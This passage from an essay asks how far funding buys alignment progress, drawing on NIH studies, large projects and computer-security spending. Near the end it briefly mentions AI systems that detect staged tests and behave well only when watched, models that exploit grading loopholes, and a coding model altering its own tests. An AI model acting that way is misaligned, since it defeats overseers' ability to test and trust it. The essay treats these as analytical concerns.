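Still, cutoff studies are useful for estimating marginal returns, because the applicants just below the line are the ones a slightly larger budget would fund. Funding could have a larger effect on each of them in alignment than at the NIH, because alignment has one dominant philanthropic funder and rejected applicants have fewer alternatives. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) also reports that Jacob and Lefgren found larger effects for younger scientists. But an AI company might hire a rejected applicant to do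 similar work, and the number of papers published would be weak evidence of whether any of them brought a trustworthy alignment method closer.

### One more dollar for a field or a country

To measure how money affects a whole area of research, economists need cases where some areas got extra money for reasons other than their promise. The NIH's rules happen to create such cases. Myers explains in an online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* that panels of specialists in a scientific subject, such as how bacteria cause disease, judge each application's quality. But the application competes for money with others sent to the same disease institute, such as the National Cancer Institute. So one application about bacteria can be funded while an equally good one is rejected, because the first went to an institute with more money or weaker competition that year.

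Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these quirks to trace NIH money to later patents by private companies. An extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 patents. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of the same project, gave 3.1 patents in the area that received the money, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the finding that the effect is clearly above zero. Grants for basic and applied research did not differ significantly in how often they helped to produce patents.

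That last result gives some support to the case for funding conceptual work with no immediate use. But basic biomedical research usually starts from methods that biologists accept, and drug companies are ready to turn its findings into products. A patent also shows that a company thought an idea was worth protecting, but there is no equivalent sign that an alignment idea will work on systems more capable than people.

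The most ambitious estimate covers the whole American economy. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined all the significant postwar changes in research budgets at five major federal agencies. They kept those that were largely unexpected and did not seem to be responses to the economy, then tracked business productivity over the next 15 years. In the December 2025 version, they estimate that non-defence research returned 140% to 210% a year.

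The return is so high because the stock of knowledge built up by non-defence research is small, worth about 3.9% of GDP (past spending less depreciation). On Fieldhouse and Mertens' estimates, 1% more of it raises output by about 0.06%. That extra 1% costs 0.039% of GDP, so a rough calculation puts the return at 0.06 divided by 0.039, or about 150% a year. Doubling the stock would raise output by only about 4%, but it would still pay for itself quickly. The argument for a much larger alignment field has the same form, since the field is cheap compared with what it might save.

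The timing doesn't carry over to AI alignment as easily. The gains in productivity became clear only 8 to 15 years after Congress changed the budget, and many people who worry about advanced AI expect dangerous systems sooner than that. Part of the delay is the time businesses take to use new knowledge, and an AI company could adopt a new training method in months. But the research itself also takes time, so if alignment researchers have only five years, they can't count on gains that took other sciences up to 15.

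Fieldhouse and Mertens also found little evidence that defence research made businesses more productive within 15 years. Secrecy may keep others from using the results, but military work also includes more product development, and its benefits may take longer to appear. They cite a 2025 study by Moretti and colleagues that did find benefits from defence research across richer countries. If secrecy is the reason, alignment research that companies keep private would also do less good than the same research if published.

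### When the money goes into pay

A bigger budget produces more research only if people do the extra work. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) points out that most research spending is salaries and that the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when the government spends more, employers bid for the same people. In American wage data, Goolsbee found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the work, aeronautical and electrical engineers gained, but civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not.

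Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme estimated to have produced 100 units of extra research would really have produced between 67 and 77. Higher pay also makes scientists more expensive for companies that get no government money, so those companies do less research.

How much of a budget increase goes to higher pay instead of more researchers depends on how many people the higher pay attracts. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on pay and the budget doubles. If a 1% rise in pay attracts about 0.5% more researchers, pay rises by 59% and staff by only 26%. If a 1% rise attracts 3% more, pay rises by 19% and staff by 68%. Large established sciences are probably nearer the first case in the short run, because physicists, for example, take years to train and nearly all of them already work in physics. Alignment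 may be nearer the second case for junior staff and engineers, since it is tiny compared with machine learning and can hire from it. It is probably nearer the first for experienced research leads.

Goolsbee treats the crowding out of private research as a drawback. If higher salaries in alignment draw researchers away from making AI more capable, that might be a benefit, at least to people who think AI is advancing too fast. But if one alignment group hires another's best people, the money mostly changes who employs them.

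Over a longer period, a funder can pay to increase the supply of scientists. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that American policy had mistakenly subsidised demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. The Congressional Budget Office now considers this in its forecasts. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe two approaches in its methods. One treats research as a stock of capital that grows with spending, and the other breaks the effect of spending into parts, including how many scientists the money trains and how well.

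### The price of changing direction

Funders can also look for people who already have the skills and persuade them to change topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated what this costs from how scientists responded when the NIH invited applications on particular subjects. According to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, by the American Council on Science and Health, he measured how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the words in their earlier abstracts with the words in the invitation. He could then see how much more money it took to attract people whose past work was less similar.

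The published paper says that even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount of money. In an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers wrote that moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a change of that size qualitatively small. Those figures imply starting funding of about $330,000 a year, which fits NIH records showing that the average new grant in 2003 was about $345,000.

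Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and found that the people who answered targeted calls seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to more than offset the extra expense. In the 2018 draft, Myers was more cautious and judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar.

These were established scientists with laboratories, staff and reputations in their old subjects. A machine-learning student has much less to give up, and someone who already studies the internal workings of neural networks may hardly need to change subject. The estimate applies better to the professors Aschenbrenner hoped to attract, and perhaps best to the physicists and mathematicians whom people like Wentworth would want for conceptual work. But they would have to move much further than one standard deviation. The cost of such a large move can't be inferred from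 the price of small ones, and some people may not make it at any price.

A funder that pays only for results makes the problem worse, because someone who spends a year learning a new subject has no results to show for that year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratory. Alignment fellowships, which pay people while they learn, partly fill this gap. Larger grants for people who already run laboratories would directly test whether money can get them to switch to alignment. The funder would have to check that they had really switched, since it is much easier to describe old work in the language of alignment than to do new work.

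### Doubling a budget in five years

The NIH's annual budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Adjusted for inflation, it grew by 76%, twice as much as in the previous decade. Then the budget almost stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation had reduced its value to 6.6% below the 2004 level. Freeman and Van Reenen used this rise and fall to study what happens when funding increases suddenly.

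| Year | Applications for new NIH grants | Awards | Share that succeeded | Share that succeeded at the first attempt | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% | $217,348 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% | $345,426 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% | $359,911 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% | $382,782 |

While its budget doubled, the NIH received more applications and funded about the same share of them. It gave 30% more new awards, but the average award grew by 59%, so most of the new money went into bigger grants. When the budget stopped growing, scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied repeatedly, which took time from research and left fewer people free to review proposals. The average winner of a new award needed 2.1 submissions in 2007, up from 1.6 in 1997.

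Young scientists fared worst. Laboratories had used the money to hire postdocs (researchers with doctorates who work under somebody else), but the number of people running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group of postdocs in the 2000s to find academic research posts.

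A simple model shows how rapid growth can leave a field with too many training places. The number of scientists this year is the number who stayed from last year plus the number who have just finished training. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and loses 5% of them a year, so it trains 50 a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 in five years, it must train between 250 and 290 people a year. After that it needs only 100 a year, so more than half of its training places are no longer needed. If it takes 20 years to reach 2,000 instead, it never needs to train more than about 148 a year.

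Expanding quickly is also more disruptive overall than expanding gradually if disruption grows faster than the size of the change. Under the common assumption that it grows with the square, opening five laboratories at once is 25 times as disruptive as opening one, while opening them one at a time is only five times as disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend raising spending steadily and setting some money aside to support laboratories when growth slows.

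It is hard to tell how much extra science the doubling of the NIH budget bought. Most of the scientific community thinks it produced a good deal. But American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not account for a larger share of the country's scientific papers. Freeman and Van Reenen caution that papers may have improved in quality, and that nobody knows what would have happened without the money. They claim that the NIH got less from spending the money quickly than it would have got from spending the same amount more evenly.

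Much of this should worry alignment funders. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold in two years, much faster than the NIH's, and the expected donations depend on the share prices of AI companies. A large class of research fellows could end up like the NIH's postdocs if the number of people able to lead teams does not grow too. Multi-year grants and reserves would help, and funders can set them up without knowing which research will succeed.

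The advice to grow slowly is harder to apply to alignment research. It assumes that a result is worth about as much in 2040 as in 2030, which is reasonable for most of medicine. If alignment research matters mainly before some dangerous system arrives, a funder might accept a lot of waste to get results earlier. Two funders who agree on every number from the NIH could still disagree about how fast to spend if one expects that system in three years and the other expects it in 25.

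### More researchers for the same progress

Even a smooth increase in funding may buy less progress over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth of technology by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is the computer chip, whose density has doubled about every two years for decades. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found that growth per researcher had declined in every industry they looked at.

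Whether this counts as falling productivity depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier draft, asked why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Twenty doublings make a chip about a million times denser. If the number of researchers grew 18-fold over that time, density per researcher rose more than 50,000-fold, even though doublings per researcher fell.

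Alignment has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can say which description would fit it. A young field may also still have easy discoveries of the kind that chip-making used up long ago. The chip example does show that a field can keep advancing at a constant rate for decades while its ideas get harder to find, if somebody keeps paying for more researchers. The chip industry could do this because everyone could tell whether the latest chip was better, and customers paid for the improvement.

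### Paying people to take longer

Scientists do different work when their funder is patient. *Incentives and Creativity*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute, a private organisation, supports people rather than projects and tolerates early failure, while NIH grants come up for renewal sooner and commit the scientist to a plan. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

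The Hughes institute chooses scientists it expects to make discoveries, and it may see promise that their past publications don't show. It also gives them prestige and generous budgets along with the extra time. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from patience alone.

Even so, it is the most relevant study here for the problem of Alice and Bob, in which funders reward whoever has visible results and lose the people working on hard questions. It suggests that a funder can get more original work by changing the terms of its grants, without spending more. But the Hughes institute had a great advantage, because biologists could look at a candidate's record and largely agree that it was excellent. An alignment funder that gives somebody seven years of freedom has to choose that person on much weaker evidence, and will take longer to find out if it chose badly.

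### The Moon, the genome and cancer

People who want a very large alignment programme often point to Apollo. In 1961 President Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon, and NASA did it in 1969. The engineers had enormous problems to solve, but physicists had understood the laws governing the journey since Newton, and rockets had already carried people into space. NASA could also test the parts separately and learn from its failures. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, engineers redesigned the capsule and the programme continued. Yudkowsky's main worry about alignment is that the first serious failure may leave no one alive to fix the problem.

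The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, had an even clearer route to its goal. Biologists had known how to read short stretches of DNA since the 1970s and now wanted to read about three billion letters. They needed faster machines, better software and a lot of staff, all of which money could buy. They could also measure how much they had read and how many errors they had made.

President Nixon compared the search for a cure for cancer to the Moon landing, and signed the National Cancer Act in 1971. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. But biologists did not yet know what made a cell cancerous. In 1976, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal chicken gene. In 2001, American regulators approved imatinib, an early drug aimed at a specific genetic fault in cancer cells. The age-adjusted death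 rate from cancer kept rising until about 1991. It has since fallen by around a third, in large part because people smoke less.

Some of the cancer money paid for the biology that later made the drugs possible, so it was not wasted. But it could not produce that biology on a fixed schedule, the way money can produce a building. If alignment is like cancer in 1971, a large budget might still be worthwhile for someone willing to wait 30 years.

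Famous projects are also a poor sample for judging large budgets. Suppose governments start 20 large projects and five succeed. If people remember all five successes but only one of the failures, large projects will seem to succeed five times out of six, when the true rate is one in four. Few people now mention Japan's Fifth Generation project, which spent a decade from 1982 trying to build computers for artificial intelligence around logical reasoning. The study by Fieldhouse and Mertens largely avoids this problem, since it includes budget increases whether or not anything memorable came of them. But most of the extra non-defence money in their data went to NASA, so the high returns they found depend a good deal on the space programme. The study also measures the programme's effect on business productivity, which was not the purpose of going to the Moon.

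Aschenbrenner's preferred model, Operation Warp Speed, belongs with Apollo and the genome project. When the programme began in 2020, vaccine makers already knew which protein on the virus to target, and regulators knew what kind of trial would show that a vaccine worked. The government could pay for several vaccines at once and buy doses before the trials finished, because the trials would soon show which ones to use. Alignment researchers can run similar trials for a known fault in a chatbot, but they have not yet agreed on how to test a method meant to control systems more capable than people.

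## What large security budgets have and have not bought

Computer security also lacks a decisive test. A year without a break-in may mean that a company's defences work, or that no skilled attacker tried them. But the field has had decades of work, a lot of money, and customers who suffer when it fails. Gartner (2025), a market research firm, forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security that year. Its newer forecast, according to Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is nearly 140 times what the main funders of AI safety expect to give that year. Yet hackers still break into some of the world's richest organisations, which looks like a bad sign for efforts to solve alignment with money.

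### Break-ins at JPMorgan and Microsoft

In 2014 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, planned to spend more than $250 million on computer security and have about 1,000 people working on it, according to Fortune's *As global tensions rise, banks need to watch for growing cyber threats* (2014). That year hackers took contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. The bank found no evidence that they had taken account numbers or passwords, according to its official notice in IEEE Spectrum's *JP Morgan Chase Contact Data of 76 Million Households*.

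The hackers who breached JPMorgan seem to have needed only one mistake. Reuters (2014), relaying a New York Times story with unnamed sources, reported that the bank's security team had overlooked a server when it introduced two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, expected to double the security budget within about five years and also expected "some wins and losses", according to Fortune's *JPMorgan’s Dimon* (2014).

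Microsoft had even more money. In August 2021 it promised to invest $20 billion over five years in building security into its products and selling security services, according to the White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021). GeekWire described this as a reported quadrupling of its spending, and said Microsoft already had more than $10 billion a year in security revenue. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $20 billion went to protecting Microsoft's own systems.

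In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government got into Microsoft email accounts at 22 organisations. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and industry experts, traced the break-in to a stolen signing key. Microsoft's servers use such keys to certify that a user has logged in, so anyone who has one can impersonate other users.

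Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company stopped replacing keys by hand after a large outage that year, and it had not finished a system to replace them automatically. The key was meant to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business and government accounts. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

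In both cases, the hackers used a gap that the company could have closed for a tiny fraction of its security budget, so a little more spending could have been extremely valuable if someone had known where to direct it. Suppose a bank has 1,000 possible weak points, each costing $100,000 to fix, and hackers will use just one of them. Fixing that one would have cost $100,000, but because the bank didn't know which one it was, it would have had to spend up to $100 million to prevent the break-in.

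That excuse is weaker for Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other large cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack. Security firms also link the same hackers to campaigns in 2009 and 2011 that targeted similar secrets. The board blamed a corporate culture that gave security investment too low a priority. It suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security had improved, so that the two would not compete for resources. Joyce (2024), a board member, credits Microsoft in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to fix its foundations.

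Money also helped to detect the hackers. The State Department had paid for a premium licence that included logs of access to its mailboxes, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. The alert went off in June 2023, and the department told Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion. The British victims did not have these logs, so British investigators struggled to check what Microsoft told them.

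Famous breaches are a biased sample, as are famous successes like Apollo. A break-in at a bank makes the news, but few people hear about the attacks its staff stopped.

### The best budget still allows some breaches

Even a company that spends the right amount on security should expect some breaches. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model. In it, a company's expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the damage a successful attack would do. Spending on security makes attacks less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar helps less than the last.

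Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million a year without any security, and spending z million dollars a year reduces the expected loss to $10/(1 + z) million. This curve belongs to one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied. The company wants to minimise the total of its spending and its expected loss.

| Spending on security | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
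| $0 | $10.00 million | $10.00 million |
| $1 million | $5.00 million | $6.00 million |
| $2 million | $3.33 million | $5.33 million |
| $2.16 million | $3.16 million | $5.32 million |
| $3 million | $2.50 million | $5.50 million |
| $9 million | $1.00 million | $10.00 million |

The company should keep spending as long as an extra dollar saves more than a dollar. On this curve, once it has spent z million dollars, the next dollar saves 10/(1 + z)² dollars. That falls to one dollar when 1 + z is √10, or about 3.16, so the best budget is about $2.16 million. At that point the company has saved an average of more than $3 for every dollar spent, but the next dollar would save only about $1. If it spent $9 million, it would be as badly off as if it had spent nothing, even though it would suffer far fewer breaches.

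At the best budget, the company still expects to lose $3.16 million a year. If each breach costs $40 million, that budget cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 25% to about 8%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach is still 56%. A breach would not show that the money was wasted or that the company should have spent more, even though a journalist could truthfully report that the company had spent more than $20 million on security and hackers got in anyway.

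For their two families of curves, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best security budget is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. This limit does not hold in general, though some readers thought it did. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives curves that fit their assumptions and justify spending close to 50%. With one technical condition relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. Willemson started from threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed price, and the prospect of removing a threat completely can justify spending more.

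Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses, because it treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a larger chance of a smaller loss with the same average. But even within the model, higher stakes justify larger budgets. If each breach in the example cost $4 billion instead of $40 million, the best budget would be about $31 million, and the yearly chance of a breach would fall to 0.8%.

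This depends on Gordon and Loeb's assumption that enough money can make the chance of a breach as small as the company likes. People who think alignment lacks the right ideas would expect spending on existing methods to stop reducing the chance of disaster at some point. If that point were 5%, getting below it would take a new idea, however much was at stake. Someone who knows how risk changes with spending can use the model to work out how much to spend, but the dispute about alignment is largely over how risk changes with spending.

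### Why big spenders suffer more attacks

Simply comparing organisations that spend different amounts gives the wrong curve, because they may also differ in how much they have to lose. Suppose a second company has ten times as much to lose as the one in the example, because it holds more valuable data and attracts more hackers. On the same curve, its best budget is √100 − 1, or $9 million, and its remaining expected loss is $10 million. It spends about four times as much as the first company and loses about three times as much. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that security spending causes breaches, when it has prevented nine-tenths of the second company's losses.

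Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a review of cyber risk research, warn that simple statistics often produce this kind of false result. To measure whether security works, researchers have to separate how well protected an organisation is from how exposed it is and how hard attackers are trying. Woods and Böhme also warn that looking only at the harm from breaches encourages fatalism. Their argument also applies to a single organisation over time. If attacks on the first company became twice as damaging, its best budget would rise by about 60%, but its losses would still rise by about 40%.

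Many firms invest in security only after a breach, which can add to the confusion. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* tried to address this with a survey of Israeli firms that also asked about a cybersecurity directive. A directive may lead a firm to take precautions whether or not it has already been breached, so it can help researchers isolate the precautions' effect. For one type of large firm, four basic precautions cut the chance of an incident within a year from 69% to 21%, according to *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), an earlier version of the study.

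The estimate is valid only if the directive affected incidents solely through the precautions, and it relies on firms reporting their own incidents. Firms with poor security may not notice break-ins, which would make the precautions look less useful than they are. Even so, the study is better evidence about marginal returns than any list of famous breaches. Its result also fits *The Drivers of Cyber Risk*, in which Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied a database of more than 100,000 cyber events. They found that financial companies suffer more attacks than others but lower average costs, which they attribute to heavier investment in security.

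Comparisons between AI companies could mislead people in the same way. The companies with the most capable models may well employ the most safety researchers and also report the most worrying behaviour, but that would not show that their researchers achieve nothing. It is also unclear what to measure. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that security policy has no agreed measures of success, and that when policymakers state a goal, it tends to be absolute, such as preventing catastrophe. A funder can't use such a goal to judge whether last year's money helped.

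### Buying security and using it

American hospitals are useful for studying wasted security spending because the law requires all of them to buy some security. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013, and found that buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. Breaches fell only at hospitals that made new technology part of their everyday routines, and even there the reduction took time.

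Angst and colleagues call the other hospitals "symbolic" adopters because they adopt technology mainly to satisfy regulators, investors or the public, like a homeowner who puts up an alarm company's sticker but never installs the alarm. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older and run for profit, and to belong to smaller hospital groups.

Angst and colleagues could not directly observe whether a hospital meant what it claimed, so they inferred the two groups partly from how each hospital's risk of a breach changed over the years. Another difference between the groups might therefore explain the results. For example, the smaller hospitals may have been just as sincere but had nobody to run the equipment. Under either explanation, equipment and staff each make the other more useful.

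An AI company could waste safety money in the same way. If it doubled its safety team but released every model on schedule, whatever the team found, its models would be no safer. Its safety spending and headcount, the figures outsiders are most likely to see, would still double. Letting the existing team delay a release might do more good than hiring anyone, and would not appear in the safety budget.

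### Removing a whole class of flaws

Some of the clearest successes in security came from changing how people build software so that a common mistake became much harder to make. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write memory they should not touch, and hackers use these errors to steal data or take control. Programmers spent decades finding these errors one at a time while adding new ones.

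Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such errors automatically. Before a program can run, Rust checks how it uses memory and rejects code that breaks its rules. Google began writing more of the new code for its Android phone software in Rust and other memory-safe languages. It reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to below 20% in 2025.

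The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their falling share was not just a result of other flaws becoming more common. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code, because old code tends to get safer as engineers find and fix its flaws. Suppose a program contains 800 undiscovered memory flaws, new code adds none, and engineers find and fix half of those that remain every two years. After six years, only 100 are left. But if new code keeps adding flaws, the total may not fall.

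Google also found that its engineers had to undo changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes written in C++. Rust therefore saved programmers work as well as preventing attacks, which gave them a reason of their own to use it. An alignment method that also made models more useful would spread for similar reasons, and it would take less money or regulation to persuade companies to adopt it.

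Rust's history does not suggest that money could have produced it on demand, though. Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, started it as a personal project in 2006, drawing on much older academic research. Mozilla began to pay for the work in 2009, the first stable version appeared in 2015, and Android started to support it in 2021. Money helped turn a promising idea into a dependable tool and helped large companies adopt it. But it took 15 years for the project to reach Android, and many people expect alignment researchers to have less time than that.

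Memory safety also removes only one class of flaw. A memory-safe language would not have stopped Microsoft's servers from accepting a consumer key for a government account, because the program could have handled its memory correctly and still applied the wrong rule.

### The cost of a proof

Mathematical proof can, in principle, rule out that kind of mistake too. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C code did exactly what a precise description required. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the computer's memory and devices. The proof covered everything the code could do, whereas testing covers only the cases that testers try.

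Writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nearly half of that effort went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Assuming $200,000 per person-year, the proof would cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. This is cheap for a component on which lives depend. But at the same effort per line, proving a system with 30 million lines would take about 69,000 person-years, even if proofs did not get harder as programs grew.

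The team kept the cost down by designing the kernel to be small and easy to reason about. The original proof also assumed, among other things, that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. If any of them didn't, the kernel could fail even though the proof was correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some versions of the kernel.

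A small proven component can protect a much larger system that nobody has proved correct. In a programme run by DARPA, an American military research agency, engineers used seL4 to separate the parts of an uncrewed helicopter's computer. Professional hackers who already had control of one part could not reach the flight controls from there. Researchers who study AI control similarly hope to confine an untrusted model without understanding everything it does.

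But the seL4 team could prove that the kernel matched its description only because they could write a complete description. "Never let this program read that program's memory" is precise enough for a proof, but "do what the user intends" isn't, because people's intentions are often vague and they sometimes discover what they wanted only after seeing the result. More money would pay for more proofs, but someone would first have to find a way to state the property that matters precisely.

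### Finding flaws by the thousand

AI models have recently made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

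One of these flaws had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The attempt that found it cost less than $50 in computing, but Anthropic could not have known beforehand which attempt would succeed. The whole search of about 1,000 attempts cost just under $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings. The gap between $50 and $20,000 shows how hindsight makes a fix look cheaper than it was.

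Finding a flaw does not make anyone safer until somebody fixes it. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, partly because Anthropic had only recently begun to report them. In a single Firefox release, Mozilla, which has a paid security team, later fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. If a project can fix 20 flaws a month and already receives 100 good reports, another 100 will not help it much.

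Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in donations to organisations that support open-source security. Since flaws are now so cheap to find, additional money may do more good if it is spent on people to check and fix them. Attackers will also get models that can find flaws, and they only need to exploit one flaw before somebody fixes it. The benefit to defenders depends on how quickly they can act while they have better tools.

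Software flaws suit this kind of search unusually well because a program can often confirm them. For example, someone can check a model's report that a certain message will crash a server by sending the message to a copy of the server. Some alignment failures are just as easy to confirm, such as a coding model altering its own tests. Others are much harder. For instance, people may be unable to tell whether a system more capable than they are gave them honest advice.

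### Weakest links and best shots

The value of extra effort depends on how a group's separate efforts combine. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. In a storm, water pours over the lowest stretch and floods everyone. This is a weakest-link problem, because the worst-defended point decides the outcome. In a best-shot problem, only the best attempt matters. For example, if several missile batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, the city survives if any of them hits it.

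In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian applied these ideas to computer systems and compared them with a third case, in which everyone's efforts add up. He found that adding people makes a system more reliable when efforts add up, but less reliable when reliability depends on the weakest link. JPMorgan's overlooked server was a weakest link. If a bank has 1,000 servers and a 99.9% chance of securing each one, it has only a 37% chance of securing them all. Strengthening the others would not protect the one it missed.

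Finding and fixing known faults in current models seems to depend mostly on total effort, since one team's fix still helps if another team finds nothing. The search for a trustworthy method for more capable systems seems closer to a best-shot problem, like the search for rare talent described earlier, because a single good method might be enough, provided other people can recognise and copy it.

Using the method may be a weakest-link problem, in which one careless company could cause a catastrophe even if every other company were careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten research groups each have a 10% chance of finding a good method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Suppose also that ten companies build dangerous systems, and each has a 90% chance of using the method properly. The chance that all ten do so is only 35%, so the overall chance of success is about 23%.

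Doubling the number of research groups would raise the overall chance to 31%, while halving each company's chance of carelessness would raise it to 39%. On these numbers, money is better spent on reducing carelessness than on finding the method. If each research group had only a 1% chance of success, doubling the number of groups would do more good than halving carelessness. The calculation assumes that the groups and companies succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if they use similar methods.

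One careless company might not be enough to cause a catastrophe. If other companies had well-aligned systems of similar ability, those systems could help people detect and contain the dangerous one. How much one company's mistake can harm everyone else depends partly on how far ahead its system is, so the risk could change as the technology develops.

A funder can also change the kind of problem people face. When Google's engineers moved to memory-safe programming languages, they no longer had to rely on every programmer avoiding every memory error. A cheap, easy-to-use alignment method could do the same for companies that would put little effort into safety, and it might be worth more than a slightly better method that only the most careful company would use.

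### An adversary that its developers build

Security staff usually face adversaries they did not create and cannot change. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a company can reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, but not the chance that hackers attack. They mention one exception. A company that sees its own employees as a possible threat can reduce that threat by giving fewer of them access to sensitive information.

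Banks can only make foreign hackers' attacks less likely to succeed, but AI developers can also make a system less likely to attempt harm. An AI system is more like an employee than a foreign hacker, and developers have much more influence over it than an employer has over staff. They choose how to train it, they can run thousands of copies in staged situations, and they can study its internal workings. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system attempts something catastrophic and a 50% chance that the attempt would succeed, for a total risk of 10%. If better alignment halved the first number and better control halved the second, the risk would fall to 2.5%.

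This advantage could shrink as systems become more capable. A foreign hacker has to find out how a bank's defences work, while an AI system might help to design the defences meant to constrain it. It might also recognise a staged test and behave well only while people are watching. If so, passing such tests would be weak evidence that the system is safe, however many of them developers paid for.

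The comparison with hackers holds even if a model isn't malicious, because a model that gets enough attempts in training is likely to find a loophole in its grading, much as hackers find an overlooked server. Researchers have long tried to defend models against people who deliberately search for such gaps, and their record is a closer comparison for alignment than the history of bank security.

### Whether anyone can fix it afterwards

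Security companies learn a lot from failure. Within about three weeks of the State Department's first alert, Microsoft had revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw that let it open government accounts, and replaced other keys. The hackers had already copied the emails, but Microsoft and its customers survived the breach and could improve their defences. People working on today's AI models can usually recover and learn from failures too.

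The comparison no longer holds if the first serious failure is irreversible, as Yudkowsky expects it to be for sufficiently powerful systems. Suppose a system has 50 serious flaws, and testers have a 99% chance of finding each one before release. There is a 39% chance that they miss at least one. A bank might accept that risk if it could fix the flaw after the first attack, but the risk would be far too high if any missed flaw would be fatal.

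People may not learn everything they need to know even from failures they can recover from. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of its key, but it still did not know how the hackers had got it when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its work nine months later. The company had not kept the logs that might have shown how. It is therefore worth paying for better records of what AI systems do, and for enough people to study them, before anything goes wrong. People could then learn more from each small failure, though this would not help after a failure that nobody survives.

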